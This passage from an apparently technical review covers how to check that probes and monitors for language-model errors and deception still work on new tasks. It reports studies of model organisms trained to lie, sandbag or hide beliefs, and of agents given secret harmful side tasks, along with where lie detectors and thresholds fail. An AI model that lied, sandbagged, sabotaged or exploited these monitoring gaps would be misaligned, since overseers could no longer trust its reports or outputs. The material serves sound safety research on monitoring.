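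Two checks count against this explanation. First, random sets of 250 entries produced about four-fifths of the gain on medical questions and nearly three-fifths of the gain on reading. The chosen entries' remaining advantage in AUROC could be due to chance on both tasks, although their average precision on reading was clearly better. Second, only 10.7% of the entries in the medical selection were related to errors in the same direction in all eight source datasets. The F-statistic ignores direction, so an entry can rank highly even if high values accompany errors in one dataset and correct answers in another.

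Most of the benefit seems to come from limiting how closely the probe can fit its training data. With 2,560 weights and between 1,300 and 2,600 examples, a probe can fit topic and style as easily as errors. Stopping training early worked about as well as selecting entries. A stronger penalty on large weights might also work, since all 14 full-size probes ended up with the strongest penalty available, but Jafar and colleagues did not test this.

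They also tried methods designed for this problem. A penalty that pushed the probe to do equally well on every source dataset lowered the medical score from 0.691 to 0.669. Replacing the activations with 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents each activation using a few of its many features, gave 0.635 on medical questions and 0.721 on reading. Keeping the 250 leading principal components did worse than keeping 250 random entries. Yoo and Skapars got much larger gains from a few components on deception data, but their best selections used labelled target examples.

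The ranking that scored best on medical data scored 0.780 on reading, slightly below random entries. A team that had picked it for its medical results would have gained nothing on reading, so the rehearsal should include the selection of settings.

The best probe beat the words-only baseline by 0.26 on reading. On medical questions, the probe that used all the entries beat it by only 0.045, which could be chance, and did worse than the baseline on AskD-English and HealthCareMagic, two collections of patients' questions. Selecting entries widened the medical gap to 0.107. Jafar and colleagues saved no token probabilities, so we don't know how the probes compare with a token-probability baseline.

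A small unlabelled batch of target data helped on some datasets and hurt on others. The gain of 0.035 from aligning one medical probe came almost entirely from a patient forum with eight errors in its test set, where AUROC rose from 0.539 to 0.819. On a set of African clinical questions, alignment lowered AUROC from 0.843 to 0.762. A team without labels could not have predicted which would happen. The distance between datasets, measured by MMD, was little help either. Its correlation with the target drop was only 0.25, and nine datasets are too few to distinguish that from zero.

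Adding labelled medical examples to the training data helped surprisingly little. The full-size probe in this test had an AUROC of 0.619 with no target labels, between 0.604 and 0.615 with one to ten, 0.627 with 20, and 0.641 with 50. Using random entries had given 0.677 without any target labels. Jafar and colleagues did not combine the two methods, so 50 labels might still improve a probe with fewer weights by a larger amount.

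The last row of the table matters most to an assessor because it shows how much the result depends on the definition of a family in step 1. When one medical dataset was left out, eight others remained in training, and the average AUROC was as high as 0.691. When all medical data were left out, it was 0.489, and selecting entries and aligning the activations did not help. Medical and non-medical tasks differ in topic, in whether the prompt contains a passage and in how answers are graded, so the study can't show which difference is responsible. A team that counted each medical dataset as a family would have reported good transfer, even though a broader definition gave chance performance on the same data.

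### How little a few families can promise

The average of the held-out scores describes a typical family, but a team deploys the probe on one particular family. The range for a single new result is a prediction interval:

mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n)

Here n is the number of families, s is the standard deviation of their scores, and t comes from Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. The five probe scores in the example, 0.81, 0.74, 0.69, 0.77 and 0.58, have a mean of 0.718 and a standard deviation of 0.089. For a 95% interval, t is 2.78, so

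0.718 ± 2.78 × 0.089 × √1.2 = 0.718 ± 0.270

The prediction interval for the sixth family's score runs from about 0.45, which is worse than guessing, to 0.99. The 95% confidence interval for the average score is narrower, at 0.61 to 0.83, but it doesn't show how a single new family might score. Adding more families would narrow the confidence interval towards zero width, but would narrow the prediction interval only to the real spread between families.

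Adding more held-out families improves the prediction, but slowly. The nine medical scores behind the average of 0.689 give a prediction interval of 0.45 to 0.93. Some of that width comes from measurement noise. An AUROC measured on 130 answers with eight errors has a standard error of about 0.11 if the true value is 0.70, so larger test sets would narrow the interval even if the probe were no more consistent.

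The formula assumes that scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful for a measure that cannot exceed 1. A simpler argument avoids that assumption. If the new family is as likely to be the hardest as any of the five already tested, it has a one in six chance of scoring below all of them. That chance falls to one in 20 only after 19 families have been tested, which is when the lowest score becomes a lower bound with 95% confidence.

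Both arguments treat the new family and the old ones as random draws from the same pool. That assumption failed in the Gemma-3 study. All the entries for the five reading datasets give a prediction interval of 0.54 to 0.99. When probes trained on reading were tested on medical questions, seven of the nine scores fell below that interval, one of them only just. No calculation on the reading scores could have revealed the problem in advance. The assessor has to compare the families themselves, checking whether the prompt contains the answer, how long the outputs are, and who or what decides that an output is wrong.

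### Staged examples of rare behaviour

Rehearsal needs labelled examples, but researchers can rarely observe and confirm a language model sabotaging a task or lying about its goals. They therefore write examples themselves, have another model write them, or get the monitored model to misbehave through instructions, incentives or training. Text that the monitored model wrote is called on-policy, and text that it did not write is called off-policy.

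*The Impact of Off-Policy Training Data on Probe Generalisation* (Kirch et al., 2025) tested how the origin of training examples affects probes for eight behaviours, including deception, sycophancy and sandbagging. The effect varied by behaviour. Changing the domain between training and test data hurt performance more than changing how the responses were produced, so a team with limited resources should probably first match the training data's subject matter to the new task.

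Kirch and colleagues also checked whether a probe's results on staged examples predict its results on natural ones. Probes that failed on examples where the model had an incentive to misbehave tended to fail on natural examples too, with a correlation of 0.793. The staged results accounted for about 63% of the variation in the natural ones, so they are a useful screen. However, the correlation leaves out deception and sandbagging, for which natural examples were not available. Kirch and colleagues predict that probes for these two behaviours may fail in real monitoring, but they are extrapolating from other behaviours, and these two are the ones for which a team most needs a proxy.

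Deception probes have transferred well to new datasets in some tests and poorly in others. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, a 2025 study from Apollo Research, trained simple probes on instructed dishonesty and role-play in Llama-3.3-70B. On more realistic scenarios, such as concealing insider trading, the probes had AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.999. In EleutherAI's later *aletheia retrospective*, all five linear probes ranked examples significantly backwards on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Building Better Deception Probes Using Targeted Instruction Pairs* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) got better results by training separate probes for particular kinds of deception, and found that the wording of the training instructions mattered a good deal.

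In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) ran a rehearsal close to leave-one-family-out testing. They elicited lies in 12 settings, including sycophancy, feigned inability and false explanations of the model's own reasoning. They then fine-tuned Gemma-3 models to judge whether they had lied, training on half the types of lie and testing on the rest. Unlike probes, these detectors change the model's weights.

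AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types of lie used in training but levelled off between 0.70 and 0.75 on other types, where fine-tuning was barely better than a good prompt. Adding more types to the training data did not help. Where detectors did transfer, the types of lie were similar on the surface. A detector trained on a model's false claims that it could not handle ASCII text worked well on models that played chess badly on purpose, since both involve apparent inability. Detectors trained on factual lies did not work on role-play. A team choosing a proxy should compare the form of the examples as well as the name of the behaviour.

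### From prompted lies to trained lies

The June 2026 study by Cooney and colleagues, from the UK's AI Security Institute, tests the most common proxy, which is lies that a model tells because it was prompted to lie. The lies that worry researchers would come from a model whose training had given it something to hide. Cooney and colleagues therefore built 13 model organisms, which are models trained to have a flaw so that researchers can study it. One type assumes that the user is a woman but denies knowing the user's gender. Another deliberately does badly on maths questions in English, and a third invents citations when asked about AI safety.

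They compared detectors on these models and on models prompted to lie about trivia. The Apollo probe follows the method of the 2025 study. The Did-You-Lie probe reads the model's activation at its yes-or-no answer to whether it lied in its last message. The unrelated-questions classifier uses the probabilities of the model's answers to 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the conversation. The table gives medians.

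| Detector | AUROC, prompted lies | AUROC, trained lies | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.87 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.93 | 0.62 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

The proxy overstated every detector's performance and ranked the detectors incorrectly. The unrelated-questions detector had the highest AUROC on prompted lies but the lowest on trained ones, so a team that used prompted lies to choose a detector would have picked the worst one. The Did-You-Lie probe had the lowest AUROC on prompted lies, but on trained lies it tied for the highest and had the best balanced accuracy of the three.

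Testing on more capable models would not have given a warning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters, prompted lies tended to be easier to detect in more capable models, with rank correlations between 0.41 and 0.71. We don't know whether this also holds for trained lies, because the organisms came from only two closely related models of 27 billion parameters.

Trained organisms differ from models prompted to lie about trivia in both the subject of the lie and how the model came to tell it. To separate these two changes, Cooney and colleagues prompted ordinary models to behave like the organisms that conceal the user's gender. The Apollo probe and the unrelated-questions classifier already had balanced accuracy close to chance on these prompted models, so the new kind of lie was enough to make them fail. The Did-You-Lie probe still had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, which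 suggests that its drop on the trained organisms came from the training. An intermediate test like this takes little work, and a team can use it to learn which change its proxy fails to cover.

Setting the threshold was a problem even before any change of task. The 2025 study reported that its probe caught at least 95% of deceptive responses at a 1% false alarm rate. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found that the released code set the threshold using individual token scores, although the probe judges a response by its average score. With the threshold set as the study described, detection fell to 73.2%.

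### A success with more varied training

Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) later got much better results in the same setting. In *Telling FIBS*, they trained probes on 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehoods. In most of them, the model answers a question truthfully or falsely, the user asks something like "Did you answer accurately?", and the model says yes or no. The truth is nearly always clear from the transcript or common knowledge, so one set of labels works for every model.

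The researchers, from the safety organisation FAR.AI, then tested the probes on AI agents that had secret instructions to carry out a second, harmful task. The probes' AUROC was 0.987 and 0.980 on two sets of agent tasks, SHADE-Arena and BashArena. The best monitors that read the agents' actions but not their reasoning scored 0.977 and 0.976.

The probes also worked on organisms with hidden goals. In one test, two organisms denied having the same goal in identical words, but one was lying. A monitor that read only the text could not have told them apart, while the best probe separated them with an AUROC of 0.995. The probe's threshold, set on familiar data, also carried over, catching 94% of the lies and flagging 3% of the honest denials.

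It is hard to say which change made the difference. The FIBS probes were trained on more varied data than those of Cooney and colleagues, and the most successful ones read many layers and tokens instead of one. The FIBS probes' score is also the difference between the probe's outputs for "Yes" and "No", which cancels out features of the conversation that affect both. More data helped on SHADE-Arena, while Hopkins and colleagues gained nothing from combining types of lie. But they had far fewer types and trained the model itself, so the two results do not directly conflict.

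The agent results have a weakness that a strict rehearsal would avoid, which is that Hollinsworth and colleagues used a different follow-up question for each set of tasks. On SHADE-Arena, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. On BashArena, where general questions caused false alarms in long sessions, they asked whether the agent had worked towards a "hidden side task". A team that did not know what form the sabotage would take could not have chosen that wording in advance.

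### What makes a proxy trustworthy

*What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop* reports that researchers at the workshop considered five things essential in work on deception detection. One was testing on new distributions. They agreed almost unanimously on two others, a way to establish what counts as a lie and a statement of the method's assumptions.

The first item is the hardest to satisfy. A model trained to claim that the sky is green may have come to believe it, or may repeat the words without any belief about it. The model isn't lying in either case, so a detector that doesn't flag the claim has not made an error. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of published model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be hiding.

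They tested whether their own organisms showed the trained belief in situations that the training had not covered. For example, they asked a model that supposedly believed its user was a woman to translate into French a sentence whose grammar depends on the speaker's gender. Across such questions, the organisms built on the two Qwen models used the trained gender 60% and 78% of the time on average. Other researchers had earlier trained an organism to believe that the user was a woman, and it assumed a man 23% of the time.

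Even careful labels can be unreliable. Hopkins and colleagues compared each model's responses under pressure with its earlier responses to neutral questions, then had GPT-5 review the contradictions. The review changed about a quarter of the labels overall, and 46% of those for a kind of sycophancy in which the model favours its own earlier statements. A detector trained or tested on such labels may score poorly on a proxy test because the labels are wrong.

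Checking for belief also biases the proxy. To show that a model is lying, researchers need some way to see what it believes, so the proxy contains only lies that at least one method can detect. Cooney and colleagues kept only examples where the model's written reasoning revealed its belief. A language model given this reasoning had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies, far higher than the probes, partly because they had chosen the examples this way. That figure would be too optimistic for a model whose reasoning shows no trace of its lies.

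A good proxy also varies only the behaviour. The pair of identical denials is the cleanest example, because a probe cannot use the wording to tell them apart. In the FIBS training data, honest and false transcripts are equally common, and Hollinsworth and colleagues controlled for the length and number of messages. Where the monitored behaviour came from a model's own output, they added examples written by other models so that a probe could not succeed by recognizing which model wrote the text.

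Staged lies may still differ from real ones in ways that nobody can check yet. Cooney and colleagues' organisms learned by imitating transcripts from prompted models, so they may resemble those models more than a model that had learned to lie on its own. They also weren't trained to evade the detectors. Both differences would tend to make lies easier to detect in the proxy than in the real task.

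One partial remedy is to use several proxies built in different ways. *SynthDeception* (2026), also from FAR.AI, is a set of artificial but realistic agent tasks from several domains. FAR.AI trains probes on it to detect deception and sabotage elsewhere, and also runs the FIBS probes on it. If a probe does well on two proxies with different authors, formats and ways of eliciting the lie, it is less likely to be relying on a shortcut they share. These two proxies come from the same organisation, so they may still share some shortcuts.

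A mismatch between the proxy and the real task also matters when a detector helps train a model. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues, 2026) used a lie detector to decide which model responses to send to expensive, trusted reviewers during training. Undetected deception fell from 34% in a model with 1 billion parameters to 14% in one with 405 billion. But the method was brittle when the detector's training data differed from the task, so a proxy test that overstates how well the detector transfers could lead a team to train on lies the detector missed.

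## Checking the detector and its threshold on a small labelled sample

A rehearsal shows how well a probe does on tasks that resemble the new one. To test it on the new task itself, the team has to label some target outputs. Suppose people can check 100 to 300 of them. In the Gemma-3 study, adding 50 target labels to the training data raised AUROC by only about 0.02, so the team will usually learn more by using its labels to test the probe. The sample can give a rough AUROC, limits on the detection and false alarm rates, and a better threshold.

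### The standard error of AUROC

Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, give a formula for how far a measured AUROC is likely to be from the true one. They developed it for radiologists' ratings of medical images, but it applies to any score:

SE = √([A(1 − A) + (E − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (C − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (E × C))

A is the AUROC, E is the number of errors in the sample and C is the number of correct outputs. Q₁ is the chance that two random errors both outscore a random correct output, and Q₂ is the chance that a random error outscores two random correct outputs. For planning, Hanley and McNeil use Q₁ = A/(2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A²/(1 + A). These formulas are exact if the scores follow exponential distributions, and they slightly overestimate the standard error for most other distributions. On 109 brain scans, they gave a standard error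 of 0.031, compared with 0.030 from a full statistical fit.

For an AUROC of 0.80, Q₁ is 0.667 and Q₂ is 0.711. With 50 errors and 50 correct outputs, the standard error is

√((0.16 + 49 × 0.027 + 49 × 0.071) / 2,500) = 0.045

| Labels | Errors | Correct outputs | Standard error | 95% interval around 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50 | 50 | 0.045 | 0.71 to 0.89 |
| 100 | 10 | 90 | 0.086 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
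| 1,000 | 10 | 990 | 0.085 | 0.63 to 0.97 |
| 2,500 | 50 | 2,450 | 0.038 | 0.73 to 0.87 |

The number of errors in the sample limits how precise the estimate can be. With only ten errors, adding 900 correct outputs barely changes the standard error, and no number of them could bring it below 0.084. If 2% of outputs are wrong, a team would have to label about 2,500 randomly chosen outputs to find 50 errors.

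The table uses symmetric intervals, which are a poor approximation when there are few errors or AUROC is close to 1. For ten errors and 90 correct outputs, the exact method that Hanley and McNeil recommend gives an interval of about 0.57 to 0.94, compared with 0.63 to 0.97 in the table.

Comparing two detectors takes more labels than measuring one. A team that tests each detector on a separate sample would need 158 errors and 158 correct outputs per detector to have an 80% chance of showing that a probe with an AUROC of 0.80 beats a token-probability baseline with an AUROC of 0.70. Scoring the same outputs with both detectors takes fewer labels, because the comparison is then within each output.

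### Limits on the two alarm rates

The false alarm rate depends only on correct outputs, which are usually plentiful, so a small sample can pin it down fairly well. If the true rate is r, the chance of seeing no false alarms in n correct outputs is (1 − r)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of r that makes this chance 5%. For 300 correct outputs it is 1 − 0.05^(1/300), or 0.99%. No false alarms in 300 correct outputs therefore supports a rate below about 1%. The same reasoning gives exact limits for other counts:

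| Result on the sample | 95% limit on the true rate |
|---|---|
| No false alarms in 100 correct outputs | At most 3.0% |
| No false alarms in 300 correct outputs | At most 1.0% |
| 3 false alarms in 300 correct outputs | At most 2.6% |
| 8 of 10 errors caught | At least 49% |
| 40 of 50 errors caught | At least 68% |

These limits assume that the outputs are independent, so 300 answers about the same ten documents provide less evidence than 300 answers about different ones. They also apply only to the population the sample came from. In *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026), a filter based on text similarity raised no alarms on 192 harmless cases, which supports a false-alarm rate below about 1.5% on similar cases. On harmless cases with new templates and source formats, it flagged 15 of 192 replies from one model (8%) and 69 of 192 from another (36%).

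### Finding errors sooner

A team can find more errors with the same number of labels by checking a larger share of the high-scoring outputs and correcting for this afterwards:

1. Score all the target outputs and divide them into bands by score.
2. Label a random sample from every band, including the lowest.
3. Give each labelled output a weight equal to the number of outputs in its band divided by the number labelled there.
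4. Calculate the rates from the weighted counts.

Suppose a monitor flags 500 of 10,000 outputs, and the team labels 100 from each of three bands:

| Band | Outputs | Labelled | Errors found | Weight | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 100 | 24 | 5 | 120 |
| Next highest scores | 1,500 | 100 | 4 | 15 | 60 |
| Lowest scores | 8,000 | 100 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

The team has found 28 errors, whereas 300 randomly chosen outputs would have contained about five. It estimates that there are 180 errors in all and that the monitor catches 120 of them, a detection rate of 67%. Without the weights, the rate would appear to be 86% (24 of 28), because flagged outputs make up a larger share of the sample than of the full set.

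Each output is weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, so the estimated counts are unbiased even if the probe is poor. The estimated detection rate is a ratio of two of these counts, so it has a small bias that shrinks as the sample grows. To estimate AUROC, the team compares every labelled error with every labelled correct output and weights each pair by the product of the two outputs' weights. The Hanley-McNeil formula for the standard error of AUROC no longer applies.

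The lowest band is the weakest part of the estimate. Finding no errors in 100 labelled outputs is compatible with an error rate of up to 3.0%. At that rate, the band's 8,000 outputs would contain about 236 errors, and the detection rate would fall to 29%. Finding one error in the sample would have added 80 to the estimated total and lowered the estimated detection rate from 67% to 46%. A probe that ranks outputs badly on the new task will leave many errors in this band, so a team that labels only high-scoring outputs could miss that the probe is failing.

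### When the threshold fails

A good AUROC on the sample doesn't show that the old threshold still works. When errors are rare, even a small rise in the false alarm rate can make most alarms false. Suppose 200 of 10,000 outputs are errors and the detector catches 160 of them. With a false alarm rate of 1%, it also flags 98 correct outputs, so 62% of the outputs it flags are errors. At 5%, it flags 490 correct outputs, and that share falls to 25%.

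Published thresholds have often drifted further than that. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested detectors of prompts that try to get round a model's safety training. They set thresholds on 200 curated instructions to give 5% false alarms, then applied them to harmless prompts from real users. A linear probe's false alarm rate was 12% to 26%, depending on the model and the prompt set. They calculated that with only 200 calibration examples, chance could explain a rate of up to about 9%. Thresholds set on real users' prompts gave rates much closer to 5%.

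Alpman and Altun saw a similar rise in false alarms with probes for unsafe prompts. A threshold set to flag 5% of harmless prompts from another dataset flagged 27% of safe prompts when the probe was trained on the same model, and 31% when it was transferred from another model. Sadhu and colleagues moved a compliance probe between regulatory domains with a threshold set for 5% false alarms. Across domain pairs, the false alarm rate had a median of 7% but reached 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile. A threshold that works on one new task may therefore fail badly on another.

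Resetting the threshold can recover a great deal with very few labels. Sadhu and colleagues also tested guard models and measured them by F1. This score combines the detection rate and the share of alarms that are genuine:

F1 = 2 × detection rate × genuine share / (detection rate + genuine share)

With its original threshold, Qwen3Guard had an F1 of 0.158 on regulatory cases, although its AUROC was 0.908. A threshold chosen with ten labelled pairs raised its F1 to 0.804. Llama Guard 3 had an AUROC of 0.749, and its F1 rose from 0.265 to only 0.580. That is below the F1 of 0.67 that flagging every case would have achieved, since half the cases were violations.

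Changing the threshold can't fix a detector that no longer ranks inputs reliably. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) applied five probes with AUROCs above 0.99 on their source data to a harder dataset without changing their thresholds. Each probe flagged between 48 and 69 of the dataset's 70 harmless inputs. The probes' AUROCs also fell to between 0.70 and 0.86, so changing the thresholds to reduce false alarms would have made them miss more harmful inputs.

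### Error rates and threshold transfer in HalluScan

A threshold can also transfer badly because the model makes more or fewer mistakes on the new task. *HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) tested six detectors that use a model's text instead of its activations. Four small models each answered 50 questions from each of three datasets, giving 200 answers per dataset. The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. Cherif chose the threshold with the best F1 on each dataset and applied it to the others. The table gives the average F1 over the six detectors. The last row, added for comparison, gives the F1 from flagging every answer.

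| Threshold chosen on | F1 on ARC-Challenge | F1 on Natural Questions | F1 on TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Natural Questions | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.06 | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| None (flag everything) | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

Cherif concludes that how well a threshold transfers between tasks depends mainly on how much their error rates differ. When most answers are wrong, a very low threshold gives a high F1, but on ARC-Challenge the same threshold flags far too many correct answers.

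The last row supports this conclusion, but it also shows that the thresholds that seemed to transfer well between Natural Questions and TruthfulQA did no better than flagging everything, so their high scores mean little. The ARC-Challenge results are very uncertain because they rest on five wrong answers, all from one model.

When the error rate may change, choosing a threshold by its false alarm rate is safer than choosing it by F1, because the false alarm rate stays the same if only the share of errors changes. The share of alarms that are genuine will still change. If a detector catches 80% of errors and flags 1% of correct outputs, 95% of its alarms are genuine when 20% of outputs are wrong, but only 62% are when 2% of outputs are wrong.

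### Recalibrating the scores

Some teams need the probe's output to be an accurate probability, for example to decide which answers are worth the cost of a review. Platt scaling, a standard way to correct the probabilities, fits two numbers to the labelled target sample:

corrected p = σ(a × s + c)

Here s is the probe's raw score, w·z + b, before σ turns it into a probability. The method assumes that the chance of an error follows this S-shaped curve and that the labelled outputs are representative of future outputs. A sample chosen by score would break the second assumption unless it were weighted.

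If only the share of errors has changed, a is 1 and the team just has to correct the odds. Suppose a probe trained on equal numbers of errors and correct outputs gives an answer a 0.90 probability of error, or odds of 9 to 1. On a task where 2% of outputs are wrong, the corrected odds are 9 × 0.02/0.98 = 0.18, which is a probability of 0.16. The team has to estimate the share of errors from its labelled sample, and if it has found only ten errors, its estimate of the odds of an error could be off by a factor of nearly two in either direction.

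The correction has to be fitted on labelled examples from the target task. Sadhu and colleagues found that Platt scaling left an average gap of 0.023 between predicted and actual rates within a domain, but 0.156 when they applied it to a different domain.

Recalibration can't change AUROC when a is positive. If a is negative, errors tend to score lower than correct outputs. With only a few errors, this could be chance, so the team should confirm it on new labels before reversing the probe's scores.

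### Conformal thresholds

Conformal prediction sets a threshold from the ranks of past scores. To aim for 5% false alarms with 200 correct target outputs, the team sorts their scores from lowest to highest and uses the 191st as the threshold. A new correct output is equally likely to fall in any of the 201 positions among those scores. Ten of these positions are above the threshold, so the chance of a false alarm is 10/201, or just under 5%.

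That guarantee holds only on average over the samples the team might have drawn. About one in 20 thresholds set this way would have a true false alarm rate above 7.7%. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives a stricter rule, based on the binomial distribution, that limits the false alarm rate with a stated confidence. To be 95% confident that the true rate is at most 5%, the team could leave at most four of the 200 scores above the threshold.

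The same approach can guarantee a detection rate, but the sample must then contain errors. If a team has 14 randomly sampled errors and sets the threshold just below their lowest score, it can be 95% confident of catching at least 80% of future errors. To catch at least 90% with the same confidence, it would need 29. If one of the sampled errors has a very low score, the monitor may have to flag most correct outputs too.

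A conformal threshold keeps its guarantee even if the probe is inaccurate or its probabilities are wrong, as long as the labelled and future outputs are exchangeable, meaning that they could be swapped without changing their joint distribution. A new group of users or an update to the model can break this assumption. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) reports that the guarantee for all classes together fails if the images or the class proportions change. A threshold set only on correct outputs keeps its guarantee if only the share of errors changes.

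Tests that use only unlabelled data are little help in deciding whether an old threshold is still safe. In *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026), MMD and a domain classifier detected a shift on every task, so they could not distinguish the tasks where conformal prediction failed badly from those where it still worked.

When the new task differs only in its mix of familiar groups, adjusting the threshold for that mix may help. *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts* (2025) tested this on hallucination detection. Ordinary conformal thresholds came close to the intended detection rate on average, but the adjusted thresholds varied less from test to test.

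Changing the threshold cannot add information that the scores lack. When Alpman and Altun set thresholds on safe prompts from the target dataset, the false alarm rate stayed close to 5% for every detector they tried, but the share of unsafe prompts detected ranged from 6% to 86%. A team that reports only a controlled false alarm rate could therefore have a monitor that misses almost all unsafe prompts.

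Even with target labels, a usable threshold may not exist. *Beyond Agreement* (2026), on ranking biomedical terms for human curators, set thresholds so that 95% of accepted terms would be correct, but on datasets left out of training, only about 90% were correct. It recommends checking thresholds on target data but warns that a small sample does not always yield a threshold that accepts a useful number of terms.

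### Checking the labels

All these calculations assume the labels are correct. Teams often use an automated grader to save time, but when errors are rare, even a fairly accurate grader can make the measured detection rate far too low. Suppose 20 of 1,000 outputs are wrong. The grader marks 18 of them as wrong, but it also marks 3% of the 980 correct outputs as wrong, which adds about 29 false errors. A monitor that catches 80% of real errors and flags 1% of correct outputs would flag about 15 of the 47 outputs marked as wrong, so its detection rate would appear to be 31% instead of 80%.

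The grader can also make a probe look more accurate than it is. If both tend to mark long answers as wrong, they will both flag many long answers that are correct, and the evaluation will count those false alarms as errors the probe caught.

The choice of grader has changed results, as Stacey and colleagues found with longer answers. Sadhu and colleagues used their detector to choose the most compliant of several responses, and used four language models as graders to measure the improvement over a random choice. The improvement ranged from 2.7 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the grader.

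Tehabsim and colleagues reviewed 40 outputs that an automated grader had marked as harmful, and only three met their stricter definition of harm. The disagreement came partly from the difference in definitions, so a team should write down what counts as an error before anyone starts labelling.

When errors are rare, the most valuable human check is to review every output that the grader marks as wrong. In the example, reviewing those 47 outputs would remove the 29 false errors and bring the measured detection rate back to about 80%. Any errors the grader missed will be among the outputs it marked correct, so the team should also review a random sample of those.

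## Deciding whether to deploy, and watching the detector afterwards

A team can roughly estimate the detector's detection and false alarm rates on the new task from a labelled sample. Whether those rates are good enough depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does, and to whom. A miss harms whoever acts on the wrong output, while a false alarm takes up a reviewer's time or, if the monitor blocks flagged outputs, keeps a correct answer from a user.

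If reviewers correct every error they see, a monitor is worth more than it costs when

share of errors × detection rate × cost of an error > share of outputs flagged × cost of a review

Suppose 5% of outputs are wrong, and a monitor catches 60% of errors and flags 10% of correct outputs. In 1,000 outputs, it flags 30 errors and 95 correct outputs. Reviewing these 125 outputs to stop 30 errors is worthwhile if an error costs more than 4.2 times as much as a review. The monitor should also beat simpler alternatives, such as token probabilities or a random spot check. Reviewing 125 randomly chosen outputs would find about six errors.

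### Four options

| Option | Evidence it requires | Who pays for mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy on the whole task | A random labelled sample on which the monitor beats token probabilities and is worth its cost even at the pessimistic limits on both rates | Users pay for misses; reviewers pay for false alarms, or users do if the monitor blocks outputs |
| Deploy only on inputs like those tested | The same evidence for one kind of input, and a reliable way to recognize that kind | Users also pay for every error on other inputs, which nothing monitors |
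| Combine with another monitor | Labelled outputs on which the combination beats each monitor alone | The team pays to run the second monitor; users pay for errors that both miss |
| Do not rely on it | A score near chance, a better baseline, or too few labelled errors to tell | Users pay for all errors unless the team checks outputs another way |

### Falling back on token probabilities

Hybrid Back-Off, which Stacey and colleagues built after their ProbeDrift tests, combines a probe with sequence probability and trusts the probe less as inputs move away from its training data. For each output, it works as follows:

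1. Measure the Mahalanobis distance from the training data, and find where it ranks among the training examples' own distances. Call this R, from 0 (closest) to 1 (farthest).
2. Give sequence probability a weight of R + 0.5, up to a maximum of 1. The probe gets the rest.
3. Convert both uncertainty scores to ranks within the test set, and take their weighted average.

If an answer is farther out than a quarter of the training examples, R is 0.25, so sequence probability gets a weight of 0.75 and the probe gets 0.25. If the answer's uncertainty rank is 0.40 by sequence probability and 0.90 by the probe, the combined score is 0.75 × 0.40 + 0.25 × 0.90 = 0.525. The probe has no influence on answers beyond the median training distance.

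The table gives prediction-rejection ratios, where 0 is no better than guessing.

| Model, answers and training data | Probe | Sequence probability | Hybrid Back-Off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, short, same dataset | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.66 |
| Llama, short, nine other datasets | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.61 |
| Gemma, short, same dataset | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Gemma, short, nine other datasets | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
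| Llama, longer, same dataset | 0.32 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| Gemma, longer, same dataset | 0.32 | −0.10 | 0.03 |

On short answers, the combination usually beat both the probe and sequence probability when the shift was mild. In the three larger shifts, its scores matched those of sequence probability exactly, so it avoided the probe's failure but gained nothing from the probe. On longer answers, it did worse than a working probe alone, because token probabilities are no better than guessing on those answers. After a shift, its scores on them were between −0.10 and 0.03.

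The method also needs the whole test set to compute the ranks. A live monitor would have to rank each new score against a stored set of earlier ones, and Stacey and colleagues did not test that version.

### Sending uncertain cases to a text-reading monitor

A cascade runs the probe on everything and sends only the uncertain cases to a slower monitor, usually a language model that reads the text. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, using conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as requests for medical advice. They trained their probes on Llama-3.3-70B's activations from synthetic conversations. On six other datasets, the probes had a mean AUROC above 0.91 and used about a millionth of the compute of a text-reading monitor. But at a 1% false alarm rate, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes cases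 and the best text-reading monitor caught 55%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither should be used alone where false alarms affect users directly.

Their cascade scores every conversation with the probe. It then sends a chosen share of conversations, those ranked nearest the median score, to the second monitor and averages the two scores. A share of 40%, for example, covers everything between the 30th and 70th percentiles.

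A cascade in which a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B read only those 40% of conversations did as well as the same model reading every conversation on its own. Even a 1-billion-parameter monitor that was weaker than the probe improved the result, which suggests the two make different mistakes. The cascade did not beat the strongest text-reading monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, but it came close with much less compute.

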